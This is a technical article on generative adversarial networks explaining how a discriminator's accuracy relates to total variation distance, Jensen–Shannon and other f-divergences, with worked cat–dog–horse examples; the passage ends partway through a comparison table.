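# Discriminator accuracy as a distance between distributions in generative adversarial networks

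## What a discriminator is and what its accuracy measures

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, most often images. The discriminator is a classifier that takes a sample, real or generated, and estimates the probability that it is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Each side's progress forces the other to improve until, if all goes well, the police can only guess whether a given note is counterfeit.

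GANs led image generation for several years but no longer do. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, ranks diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many small steps, above GANs at following a written prompt. GANs are still used where a picture must be generated in a single step, and engineers also add a GAN-style loss to diffusion training to get one-step generators.

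Suppose the best possible classifier receives real and generated samples, mixed in equal numbers, and labels 65% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. If the two distributions are bell curves of equal width, we can calculate exactly how far apart their centres are from this accuracy. The best classifier cuts halfway between the centres, and it is right 65% of the time when they are about 0.77 standard deviations apart. For photographs of faces there is no such curve, and it is open to dispute whether 65% amounts to a distance at all.

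### The game and how training runs

The generator G takes in noise, a list z of random numbers drawn from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. In an example from the *Generative Adversarial Networks* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, z has 100 numbers and G(z) has 784, the grey values of a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a piece of clothing. The same z always gives the same picture, so all the variety comes from z. Because z is random, G defines a probability distribution over pictures, called the generated distribution q.

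There is no known formula for p, the distribution of the real data, or for q, the distribution of the generator's outputs. A GAN has only a training set drawn from p and a generator that draws samples from q. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, needs the model's probability for each training example. A GAN needs only samples, because a classifier can compare two sets of samples without knowing any probabilities.

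The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs D(x), a number between 0 and 1. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, spells out the assumption behind reading this number as the probability that x is real: half of the samples that D receives are real. One quantity, the value function, then scores both networks:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average over real samples x in the first term and over noise z in the second, and the logarithms are natural. Neither logarithm can exceed zero, so V is at most zero, and it approaches zero only as D approaches 1 on every real sample and 0 on every generated one. If D outputs ½ for every sample, V is −2 log 2, about −1.39. Training D raises V and training G lowers it, which is usually written as min_G max_D V(D, G).

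Accuracy is computed separately from this formula. An output of D above ½ counts as "real" and any other output as "generated", and accuracy is the share of correct labels when both kinds of sample are equally frequent. V also depends on how confident D is. Suppose two discriminators are each right on 65% of the real samples and 65% of the generated ones. If one always assigns a probability of 0.65 to the label it picks, V is about −1.29, slightly better than always answering ½. If the other always assigns 0.99, V is about −3.24, far worse than always answering ½.

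Training alternates between the two networks. One round of the algorithm of Goodfellow and colleagues goes like this:

1. Draw a small batch of noise and a small batch of real samples, and run the noise through G.
2. Change D's parameters by one gradient step in the direction that raises V on these batches. Do steps 1 and 2 k times, with fresh batches each time.
3. Draw a new batch of noise and, with D fixed, change G's parameters by one gradient step in the direction that lowers V.

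G learns only from a gradient passed back through D and never receives a real picture as input. The gradient measures how D's output would change if each pixel of a generated picture changed slightly, and this is used to calculate how each parameter of G should change.

Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step per generator step (k = 1), which takes the least computation. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, used two to train BigGAN, a large image model. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, used five with a critic, which is a discriminator that outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability. Goodfellow and colleagues did not train D to completion before each generator step because that would take too much computation and because, on a finite training set, D would overfit, memorizing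 the training samples instead of learning what real samples have in common. They expected D to stay near its optimum as long as G changes slowly enough.

Step 3 comes in two common versions. With the minimax loss, G minimises log(1 − D(G(z))), the only part of V that depends on G. With the non-saturating loss, G minimises −log D(G(z)). Both push G towards samples with a high D(G(z)), but the non-saturating loss keeps the gradient large when D(G(z)) is close to 0, so people often prefer it in practice. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026), a guide to generative AI, describes D as a training device because, once training ends, making a new picture takes only fresh noise and G.

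### Whose accuracy, on which samples

"The accuracy of the discriminator" can mean three quite different numbers.

The best achievable accuracy, a*, is the accuracy of the best possible classifier on the true distributions p and q. It doesn't depend on any network or training set. If p and q are the same distribution, a* is exactly 50%. If both are normal distributions, you can calculate a* with a table of the normal distribution, but nobody can compute it for photographs because nobody knows p. The 65% in the opening question is a value of a*.

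What people can measure is the accuracy of a freshly trained classifier on held-out data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure. Collect equally many real and generated samples, label them 0 and 1, shuffle them, and split them into a training part and a test part. Train a new classifier on the training part, then count:

measured accuracy = correct labels in the test part ÷ size of the test part

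If p and q are equal, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy on 1,000 test samples should average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Accuracy well above 50% is evidence that p and q differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also liked that accuracy is easier to understand than the output of most statistical tests, because it is the percentage of samples the classifier labels correctly.

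A trained classifier's held-out accuracy is a lower bound on a*, apart from sampling error, because a* is the best accuracy any classifier can achieve. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (Rafi, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) reports a classifier with close to 100% test accuracy at separating photographs of faces from faces made by StyleGAN, a well-known GAN, so a* must be close to 100% there too. A score of 50% would have been much weaker evidence about a*, because a different architecture or starting point might have found a boundary that this classifier missed. Rafi and colleagues note this risk and train several architectures to reduce it.

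The discriminator's running accuracy during GAN training is the easiest kind of accuracy to obtain, because it is a byproduct of the training loop, and I think it is the easiest to misread.

The generated distribution keeps changing while D learns, and the real samples that D labels are the same ones it trains on. Brock and colleagues tested BigGAN's discriminators on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The discriminators classified over 98% of the training images correctly but only 50–55% of the validation images, which are also real photographs but were not used in training. D had memorised its training set, but Brock and colleagues did not count this as a fault, since D is meant to give G a useful learning signal, not to generalise.

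Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, observed the same effect develop during training. They trained a successor of StyleGAN on face datasets of different sizes. D's outputs for real and generated images overlapped at first, then drifted apart, while D's accuracy on a separate validation set fell. The smaller the training set, the sooner the generated images stopped improving. Much of the growing separation came from D memorizing the training images, so it was not reliable evidence that p and q were moving apart.

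Their remedy was to distort the images at random before D receives them, and to adjust the amount of distortion to keep a chosen statistic near a target. The statistic is the average sign of D's output on real training images, and the target is 0.6, which means D puts about 80% of those images on the "real" side. In such a run, the engineers largely set the running accuracy on real images by choosing the target. Augmentation does not always cure the problem. In *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021), discriminators trained with a recent augmentation method still did badly on validation images.

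The running accuracy can also be too low if D has had too few steps to adapt to the latest G. The loss is no more reliable. In the clothing example from Dive into Deep Learning, the discriminator's loss, which is −V, was about 1.05 after 20 passes through the data, below the 1.39 expected from guessing. The textbook warns that on images the loss curves alone cannot distinguish a poor generator from an overfitted discriminator.

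### What "far apart" can mean

A density is a function p(x) whose integral over any region is the probability of that region. A distribution has a density only if every region of zero volume has zero probability. The clothing generator's distribution q has no density, because the generator turns 100 numbers into 784 and its pictures therefore all lie on a surface with zero volume in the space of possible pictures. The support of a distribution is the region where its probability lies, so the support of q lies on that surface.

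A metric is a distance in the strict sense. It is never negative, and it is zero only between a distribution and itself. It is symmetric, so d(p, q) = d(q, p). It also obeys the triangle inequality, d(p, r) ≤ d(p, q) + d(q, r), so going through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. A divergence only has to be non-negative and zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. Writers on GANs often call both "distances".

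The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event A:

TV(p, q) = sup over A of |p(A) − q(A)|

An event is any set of samples, such as all pictures with a dog in them. Total variation distance (TV) is a metric that ranges from 0 to 1.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average, under p, of the logarithm of the density ratio p(x)/q(x):

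KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) dx

It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if p puts probability somewhere that q puts none.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with their equal mixture, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

JS is symmetric and runs from 0 to log 2, about 0.69. Its square root is a metric, though JS itself is not. Arjovsky and colleagues leave the two factors of 1/2 out of the formula, although their value of log 2 for distributions with no overlap requires them. JS matters for GANs because Goodfellow and colleagues showed that V, at the best possible D, is a simple function of it.

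If the real pictures are half cats and half dogs, and a generator makes perfect cats but no dogs, these measures take very different values. TV is 0.5, because the event "dog" has probability 0.5 under p and 0 under q. KL(q‖p) is log 2, about 0.69, while KL(p‖q) is infinite, because q gives dogs zero probability. JS is about 0.22. The best classifier calls every dog real and every cat generated, and is right 75% of the time.

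There are four main views of what a discriminator's accuracy measures. One is that accuracy is a distance, so a best possible accuracy a* of 65% means a total variation distance (TV) of exactly 0.3. Another is that accuracy measures only how much p and q overlap, not how far apart their non-overlapping parts are. A third is that any measured accuracy reflects what one class of functions, such as networks of a given architecture, can detect. The fourth is that the discriminator's output inside a GAN is a signal in a game, which can continue without any distance between p and q shrinking.

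## The first view: the best accuracy is itself a distance

On the first view, the accuracy of the best possible classifier, a*, is a distance on a different scale. Anyone who knows a* can calculate the exact total variation distance (TV) between the real distribution p and the generated distribution q, without knowing anything else about p or q. The proof is short, and an example with only three possible pictures is enough to follow it.

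Suppose the only possible pictures are one cat, one dog and one horse. Half of the real pictures show the cat, 30% the dog and 20% the horse, so p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The generator makes too few cats and too many horses, with q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

### From the best decision rule to total variation

A classifier receives one picture, which is real or generated with equal probability. Its best rule is to choose the class whose distribution has the higher density at that picture, or the higher probability if the set of pictures is finite. So it should label the cat real and the horse generated, and it can give the dog either label. We can derive the accuracy of this rule in four steps.

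1. A picture x turns up as a real one with probability ½p(x) and as a generated one with probability ½q(x). Calling x "real" therefore adds ½p(x) to the accuracy, and calling it "generated" adds ½q(x).
2. The best rule takes the larger amount at every x, so a* = ½ Σ max(p(x), q(x)).
3. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them, so max(p, q) = ½(p + q) + ½|p − q|.
4. The probabilities in p add up to 1, and so do those in q. This gives a* = ½ + ¼ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

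The sum in the last step is twice the TV. The event on which p exceeds q by the most is the set of all pictures that are more common under p. Whatever surplus p has there, it must have an equal shortfall on the other pictures, because both distributions add up to 1. The surplus is therefore half of Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, and

a* = (1 + TV)/2, or equally TV = 2a* − 1

In the example, the larger probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, and half their sum is 0.65. The generator produces cats with probability 0.3 lower than in the real data, so TV is 0.3, and (1 + 0.3)/2 is also 0.65.

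Tang (2020), in *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets*, gives the same derivation for densities, with integrals in place of sums. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026), a paper on detecting and watermarking generated images, states the result in terms of errors: the lowest possible error rate is half the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome, here ½(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 35%. The finite version also applies to real videos, since only finitely many videos of limited length and fixed resolution are possible.

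The formula also applies to a generator that has no ordinary density, such as the one for clothing pictures. Both distributions always have densities relative to their equal mixture, m = (p + q)/2, and the four steps work with those densities too.

### What a weaker classifier proves

Any classifier that gives each picture a fixed label amounts to a set R of pictures that it calls real. It is right about the share p(R) of real pictures and about the share 1 − q(R) of generated ones. Its accuracy a is the average of the two shares, so

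2a − 1 = p(R) − q(R) ≤ TV

The inequality holds because TV is the largest such difference over all sets. If a classifier has 60% accuracy on the true distributions, TV is therefore at least 0.2, no matter how the classifier works or how badly it was trained. Guessing at random on some pictures can't beat the bound, because the resulting accuracy is an average of the accuracies of several fixed classifiers.

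The accuracy of any one classifier is only a lower bound on the best accuracy, so a low score doesn't show that two distributions are close. There are eight ways to label the cat, the dog and the horse as real or generated. Two of them have an accuracy of 65%, four have exactly 50%, and two have 35%. Six of the eight therefore do no better than chance, even though the two distributions clearly differ.

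### Two bell curves

The same rule works for continuous data. Let p and q be normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means δ apart. The density of p is higher on its own side of the midpoint, so the best classifier cuts there. It is right about a sample when the sample falls less than δ/2 beyond its own mean in the direction of the other one. The probability of this is the same for both classes:

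a* = Φ(δ/2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For δ = 1 this gives 69%, and a TV of 0.38. For δ = 2 it gives 84%, and for δ = 4 about 98%.

The formula also holds in more dimensions if both distributions are equally spread in every direction, with δ as the straight-line distance between the means. This makes Gaussians convenient for testing. In *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025) checked a method for estimating the lowest possible error on 16-dimensional Gaussians. They knew the correct answer was 0.1586553, the value at δ = 2.

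### Why TV deserves the name

Because TV is a metric, it is zero only if p and q are the same distribution. So a* is 50% only when the generator is perfect.

The triangle inequality applies to the number of percentage points by which the best accuracy exceeds chance, which is 50%. For example, suppose a third distribution, r = (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), is halfway between p and q. The best accuracy is 57.5% both for p against r and for r against q. Each is 7.5 points above chance, so the best accuracy for p against q can be at most 15 points above chance, and in this example it is exactly 15.

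The other strength of TV is that it limits how much any property of the pictures can differ in frequency between the real and the generated ones, even if nobody has tested that property. Few measures of generator quality do this. If a* is 65%, then the share of pictures with horses, with blurred edges, or with any other property can differ by at most 30 percentage points. Similarly, the average of any score between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 0.3.

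### The log loss measures a different distance

A GAN's discriminator doesn't maximise accuracy. It maximises the value function V, which scores the logarithm of the probability that D gives to the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues found the best D by treating each picture separately. A picture x contributes

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))

to V. The derivative with respect to D(x) is p(x)/D(x) − q(x)/(1 − D(x)), which is zero at

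D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is a maximum because both logarithms are concave. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that D*(x) is also the true probability that x is real when real and generated pictures are equally frequent. Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018) proved in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* that no other discriminator reaches the same V, as long as q is positive almost everywhere.

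| | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real probability p | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Generated probability q | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Best discriminator output D* | 5/7 | 1/2 | 2/7 |
| Best label | real | either | generated |

For the two bell curves, D* is an S-shaped curve that passes through ½ at the midpoint. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, can represent this curve exactly with one weight and one constant. But nobody knows the shape of D* for photographs.

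To find the value of V at D*, write p/(p + q) as ½ · p/m, where m is again the equal mixture. Its logarithm is −log 2 + log(p/m). The average of log(p/m) under p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) from p to m, and the generated pictures give the matching term for q. Altogether

V(D*, G) = −2 log 2 + KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) = −log 4 + 2·JS(p, q)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the example m is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35). Each of the two KL terms is 0.5 log(0.5/0.35) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.35), or about 0.066. JS is therefore 0.066 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and V is −1.253. When D answers ½ every time, V is −1.386.

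So one function, D*, leads to two distances. D* is above ½ exactly where p exceeds q, and cutting it at ½ gives the most accurate classifier. The difference lies in how the two scores treat confidence. Write t(x) = |2D*(x) − 1| for the confidence of D* about x, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for certainty, and average over the mixture m:

TV = average of t(x)

JS = average of log 2 − h((1 − t(x))/2)

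Here h(u) = −u log u − (1 − u) log(1 − u) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability u. In the example, t is 3/7 for the cat and the horse, which together make up 70% of the mixture, and 0 for the dog. The average of t is 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3, as it should be.

The discriminator's confidence counts toward accuracy in proportion to how far it is above chance. With log loss, the weight grows faster than the confidence does, so being slightly confident counts for little and being nearly certain counts for a lot. Other losses weight confidence differently and so lead to other divergences.

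JS, like TV, reaches its minimum only for equal distributions and its maximum only for distributions with no overlap. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves this for JS, whose minimum is zero and maximum is log 2. The halfway distribution r shows why JS itself is not a metric. JS is about 0.017 from p to r and 0.017 from r to q, a total of 0.034, but it is 0.066 from p directly to q. This violates the triangle inequality, which requires the path through r to be at least as long as the direct path. The square root of JS satisfies the inequality here, since the path through r is 0.261 and the direct path is 0.258.

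### Weaker discriminators and practical use

An imperfect discriminator also gives a lower bound on JS. V can't exceed its value at D*, so JS ≥ (V + log 4)/2 for any D. The earlier discriminator, which labels 65% of each class correctly and always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.65, has a V of −1.295, so JS is at least 0.046. If it assigns 0.99 every time instead, V falls to −3.24 and the bound becomes negative, which is uninformative because JS is never negative. Its accuracy still shows that TV is at least 0.3, because overconfidence changes the log loss but not the chosen labels.

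In *PolyGraph Discrepancy*, Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues (2025) turned the bound on JS into a score for models that generate graphs (networks of nodes and links, such as molecules). They described each graph by a list of numbers, trained a classifier on half of the graphs, and computed the bound on the other half. The score is the square root of this bound and ranges from 0 to 1. In one test, they compared six versions of a graph generator that took different numbers of steps per graph. The score fell almost linearly as the share of valid graphs rose, with an absolute correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.71 to 0.83 for older measures, which had no fixed scale.

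This is good evidence that treating accuracy as a distance can be useful for fairly simple objects. The evidence also covers only what the descriptions capture. Krimmel and colleagues note that the distance between the descriptions is only a lower bound on the distance between the graphs.

Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues also analysed GANs trained directly on accuracy. With equal class frequencies and an unrestricted discriminator, the generator minimises TV. But the best discriminator outputs only 0 or 1, except at ties, and jumps between them. Where the output is flat, the generator has no slope to follow, which makes accuracy hard to train on directly.

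In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this version had a Fréchet Inception Distance (a common measure of image quality, where lower is better) above 300 after 20 passes through the data. With a penalty that keeps the discriminator's slope moderate, the distance was 44.2. TV is a poor distance to train on without such a penalty, though it may be the easier one to interpret.

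### How closely the two distances agree

Since TV and JS both average a function of the same confidence t, each one limits the other:

log 2 − h((1 − TV)/2) ≤ JS ≤ TV · log 2

Both sides follow because log 2 − h((1 − t)/2) is convex in t. Its average is therefore at least its value at the average t, which gives the left side. It also lies on or below the straight line between its endpoints, 0 at t = 0 and log 2 at t = 1, which gives the right side.

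Sason (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures*, proved the lower bound by a different method and showed that a pair of two-outcome distributions attains it. Briët and Harremoës had derived it independently in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008). *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) credits the upper bound to Lin.

For a TV of 0.3, JS can lie between 0.046 and 0.208, and the table shows what determines where a pair of distributions falls in that range.

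| p | q | a* | TV | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0.65) | (0.65, 0.35) | 65% | 0.3 | 0.046 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 65% | 0.3 | 0.066 |
| (0.3, 0.7, 0) | (0, 0.7, 0.3) | 65% | 0.3 | 0.208 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.3) | 70% | 0.4 | 0.082 |

In the top row, the best classifier is 65% confident about every picture. In the third row, it is certain about 30% of the pictures and can only guess on the rest. Its accuracy is the same in both rows, but JS is more than four times as large in the third. The third pair reaches the upper bound exactly, although *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* says equality holds only for distributions that are identical or do not overlap.

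The last two rows are harder to reconcile with the first view. The pair in the bottom row is farther apart than the pair above it by accuracy, but much closer together by JS. If the two pairs came from two generators, which generator was better would depend on the score used. So the accuracy is a distance, but it is not the only one, and it does not determine the distance that a GAN's discriminator estimates.

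The bounds do guarantee agreement at the extremes. When either distance shrinks to zero, so does the other, and both reach their maximum together.

### What the reading assumes

The best accuracy depends on the class frequencies as well as on the distance between p and q. If 90% of the pictures are real, a classifier that labels everything real has an accuracy of 90%. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) proves that no classifier can do better when p and q are equal. Unequal frequencies can also hide a difference between p and q. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues give the example p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.4, 0.6), with 40% of the samples real. Both outcomes are then more likely to be generated than real, so the best classifier labels every sample generated and is right 60% of the time. It could do this without looking at the samples, although TV is 0.1.

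Three further conditions concern the discriminator. It must be free to take any form, which Biau and colleagues call an idealised view because every real discriminator is a network with a limited set of parameters. The averages must be over the true distributions, because a finite sample adds error. D must also have reached its optimum for the current generator. If any of these conditions fails, the equation for a* becomes at best the one-sided bound. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* similarly notes that its own formula doesn't guarantee that a trained detector will find the best rule.

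Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument that GAN training works on these assumptions. In their convergence proposition, q converges to p if both networks have enough capacity, D reaches its optimum at every step, and each update of q improves V(D*, G).

The proof depends on the shape of V. For a fixed D, the part of V that involves the generator is an average over q, so it is linear in q. Choosing the best D for each q gives the maximum of many such linear functions, which is convex, like a bowl. Since JS is zero only when q = p, there is a single lowest point, and small enough steps downhill lead to it. In the three-picture example, moving q halfway to p, which gives (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), cuts TV from 0.3 to 0.15 and JS from 0.066 to 0.017.

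That step changes the probabilities of the cat and the horse directly and leaves the dog's unchanged. A GAN can't do this, because training changes the parameters of the generator network, and a change that produces more cats may also alter the dogs. V is convex in q but generally not in those parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues raised this problem, writing that a network generator "introduces multiple critical points in parameter space", which are points where the gradient is zero and training can stall. They had no theorem that resolved it and relied on how well such networks perform in practice.

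The generator may have no parameter setting that gives q = p. Biau and colleagues consider an exact match a very special case of no practical interest, because real data are too complex. They prove that, under certain conditions, a single generator achieves the smallest JS. One condition is that the generator can produce any mixture of two distributions it can produce, which networks of a fixed size don't generally satisfy.

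Tang removed that obstacle. The real data came from a randomly initialised network with the same architecture as the generator, so a perfect setting of the parameters was certain to exist, and the supply of training data was unlimited. Training still failed to find that setting, even when the network only applied a linear transformation and a shift to 1,024 random numbers. The experiment doesn't contradict the proposition, because Tang used a Wasserstein critic rather than the log loss, and five critic steps per generator step don't guarantee an optimal critic. But it suggests that searching the parameter space is a serious difficulty even when the target is simple and the generator can represent it.

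## How the discriminator's loss selects a divergence

For any loss, the lowest average loss that a discriminator can reach is a constant minus a multiple of some divergence between p and q. Accuracy gives total variation distance (TV) and the log loss gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), because the two scores reward confidence differently. The choice of loss therefore determines which divergence the generator reduces, at least in the ideal case where the discriminator is always optimal.

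### The family of f-divergences

All these divergences depend only on the density ratio u = p(x)/q(x). Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, use the general form

D_f(p‖q) = ∫ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)) dx

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If p and q are equal, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. It can't be negative, because the ratio averages 1 under q (or less, if q misses part of p), and the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average.

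In the cat, dog and horse example from the preceding section, the ratios are 2.5, 1 and 0.4. With f(u) = ½|u − 1|, the formula gives TV, which is 0.3 here. With f(u) = u log u, it gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q), which is 0.275. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) cites a proof that TV and its rescaled versions are the only f-divergences that are metrics.

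### A bound that needs only samples

This formula can't be used on photographs because it requires both densities, which are unknown. *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization* (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, 2008) replaced it with a lower bound made of two averages that can be estimated from samples.

The bound rests on a fact about convex curves: the curve is the upper edge of all the straight lines that touch it from below. The touching line with slope t has the height tu − f*(t) at u, where

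f*(t) = sup over u of {tu − f(u)}

is the convex conjugate of f. The derivation then takes three steps.

1. Choose any slope T(x) for each sample x. The line lies on or below the curve, so f(p/q) ≥ T(x)·p(x)/q(x) − f*(T(x)).
2. Multiply both sides by q(x), which removes the ratio from the first term on the right.
3. Integrate over x:

D_f(p‖q) ≥ E_p[T(x)] − E_q[f*(T(x))]

The two sides are equal if each line touches the curve at the true ratio, which means T*(x) = f′(p(x)/q(x)). A network that maximises the right-hand side therefore learns a function of the density ratio, even though the ratio does not appear in its training objective.

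For KL, f*(t) is exp(t − 1) and T* is 1 + log(p/q), so the best T in the example is 1.92 for the cat, 1 for the dog and 0.08 for the horse. These values give the full KL divergence of 0.275. Values closer to 1, such as 1.5, 1 and 0.5, give 0.217, and a T of 1 everywhere gives 0.

Nguyen and colleagues also gave conditions under which the estimate approaches the true KL as the number of samples grows. The true KL must be finite, and the class of functions must contain the true ratio yet be small enough to identify it from the samples. For smooth functions of d variables, their guarantee requires more than d/2 derivatives. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 variables, so the ratio would need more than 392 derivatives, which nobody can check for photographs.

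### From the bound to f-GAN

Nowozin and colleagues used the bound to train generators. They trained one network, which outputs T(x), to raise the bound and trained the generator to lower it. The first network's final layer keeps T within the range where f* is finite. For example, if T is log D, with D between 0 and 1, and f*(t) is −log(1 − exp(t)), the bound becomes the original GAN value function, E_p[log D] + E_q[log(1 − D)].

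Discriminator accuracy can also be tracked while training any f-GAN. Since f′ never decreases, the optimal output T* = f′(p/q) is above f′(1) only where p exceeds q, so the discriminator can classify a sample as real when its output is above f′(1). This threshold is 1 for KL and −log 2 for the original GAN, where it corresponds to D = ½.

The choice of f matters when the generator can't match the data. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of several, using different divergences. The best fit under KL(p‖q) had a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 1.83, while under KL(q‖p) they were 1.58 and 1.63. KL(p‖q) heavily penalises a generator that misses part of the data, so it favours a wider curve. The trained networks came close to these fits, and each scored best on the divergence it was trained with. The estimated divergences were 1% to 10% below the smallest values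 any single bell curve could reach, which is expected because the estimates are lower bounds.

On photographs, the choice of divergence made less visible difference. Nowozin and colleagues trained the same networks on 168,103 pictures of classrooms with the original GAN objective, KL and the squared Hellinger distance, and judged the results equally realistic. In theory, the learned distributions differ only if the generator is not flexible enough to match the data. However, they compared the pictures by eye, and a generator can leave out half the classrooms and still produce equally realistic pictures.

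### Choosing the loss directly

One can also start from a classification loss and derive the divergence. Balsubramani (2018), in *Linking Generative Adversarial Learning and Binary Classification*, gives a general rule for this and notes that decision theorists had already derived it many times. The table shows four cases with equal numbers of real and generated samples. D is a probability, s is an unbounded score, and the last column uses the cat, dog and horse example.

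| Loss | Penalty on a real sample | Penalty on a generated sample | Lowest average loss | Divergence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if the label is wrong | 1 if the label is wrong | (1 − TV)/2 | total variation distance, TV | 0.300 |
| Log | −log D | −log(1 − D) | log 2 − JS | Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS | 0.066 |
| Squared | (1 − D)² | D² | 1/4 − Δ/8 | triangular discrimination, Δ = ∫ (p − q)²/(p + q) | 0.257 |
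| Exponential | exp(−s) | exp(s) | 1 − H²/2 | squared Hellinger distance, H² = ∫ (√p − √q)² | 0.135 |

As with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, an imperfect discriminator gives only a lower bound on the divergence. The gap is proportional to the excess risk, Balsubramani's term for how much the discriminator's average loss exceeds the lowest possible average loss.

The least-squares GAN uses the squared loss and was designed to fix a weakness of the log loss. As *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) explains, the log loss's gradient vanishes for generated samples that are on the "real" side of the discriminator's boundary but still differ from real data. In *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), the discriminator is trained to output b on real samples and a on generated ones, and the generator is trained to bring the output on its samples to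 c. If b − c = 1 and b − a = 2, for instance with b = 1, a = −1 and c = 0, the generator minimises the Pearson χ² divergence between p + q and 2q, which equals ∫ (p − q)²/(p + q), the triangular discrimination in the table. The result doesn't cover the equally natural choice c = b, where the generator's target is the same as the discriminator's target for real samples.

Welfert, Kurri and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing GAN Training Instabilities via Tunable Classification Losses*, put several of these losses on one dial. If the discriminator gives probability P to the correct label, its α-loss is

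α/(α − 1) · (1 − P^((α − 1)/α))

At α = ½ the loss is 1/P − 1, which leads to the Hellinger distance. As α approaches 1 it becomes the log loss, and as α goes to infinity it becomes 1 − P, which leads to the total variation distance. Smaller values of α penalize confident mistakes more heavily. If the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01, the loss is 99 at α = ½, 4.6 at α = 1 and 0.99 as α goes to infinity.

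Welfert and colleagues also proved that symmetric f-divergences are equivalent in convergence, meaning that if one of them goes to zero over a sequence of generators, so do the others. This can only be true of divergences with a finite maximum. The sum of KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) is symmetric, but it stays infinite as long as the generator misses any part of the data, however small.

If different losses lead to the same final result, the reason to prefer one is how training reaches it. Welfert and colleagues gave the discriminator and the generator different values of α. On a ring of two-dimensional Gaussian clusters, tuning both values made vanishing and exploding gradients rarer, and the generator left out clusters less often. On photographs of faces and classrooms, image quality depended less on the learning rate and the length of training than it did with the original or the least-squares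 GAN.

### Accuracy at every class frequency

So far the classifier has received equally many real and generated samples. Reid and Williamson show what happens if that frequency varies. Let π be the share of real samples. Someone who ignores the samples and always names the more common class makes errors at a rate of min(π, 1 − π). Let g(π) be the amount by which the best classifier lowers that error rate:

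g(π) = min(π, 1 − π) − ∫ min(π p(x), (1 − π) q(x)) dx

Every f-divergence is then a weighted sum of these gains over all class frequencies:

D_f(p‖q) = ∫ g(π) γ(π) dπ, with γ(π) = f″((1 − π)/π)/π³ and π from 0 to 1

Österreicher and Vajda had published this representation in 1993. Reid and Williamson linked it to a similar, older representation of classification losses and used the two to derive new bounds. The weight function γ shows at a glance what a divergence counts:

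- For TV, all the weight is at π = ½.
- For triangular discrimination, the weight is 8 at every frequency.
- For JS, it is 1/(2π(1 − π)), which rises towards both ends.
- For KL(p‖q), it is 1/(π²(1 − π)), which rises much faster as real samples become rare.

The best achievable accuracy a* is ½ + g(½), so it fixes the gain at only one frequency and barely constrains the rest of the curve. The three pairs from the preceding section, which all have an a* of 65%, show how much the rest can vary. In the table, "graded" is the cat, dog and horse example, "all-or-nothing" is the pair where the best classifier is either certain or guessing, and "even" is the pair where it is equally confident about every picture.

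| Pair | p | q | Best accuracy, 50% real | Best accuracy, 30% real | Best accuracy, 10% real | JS | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 65% | 71% | 90% | 0.066 | 0.275 |
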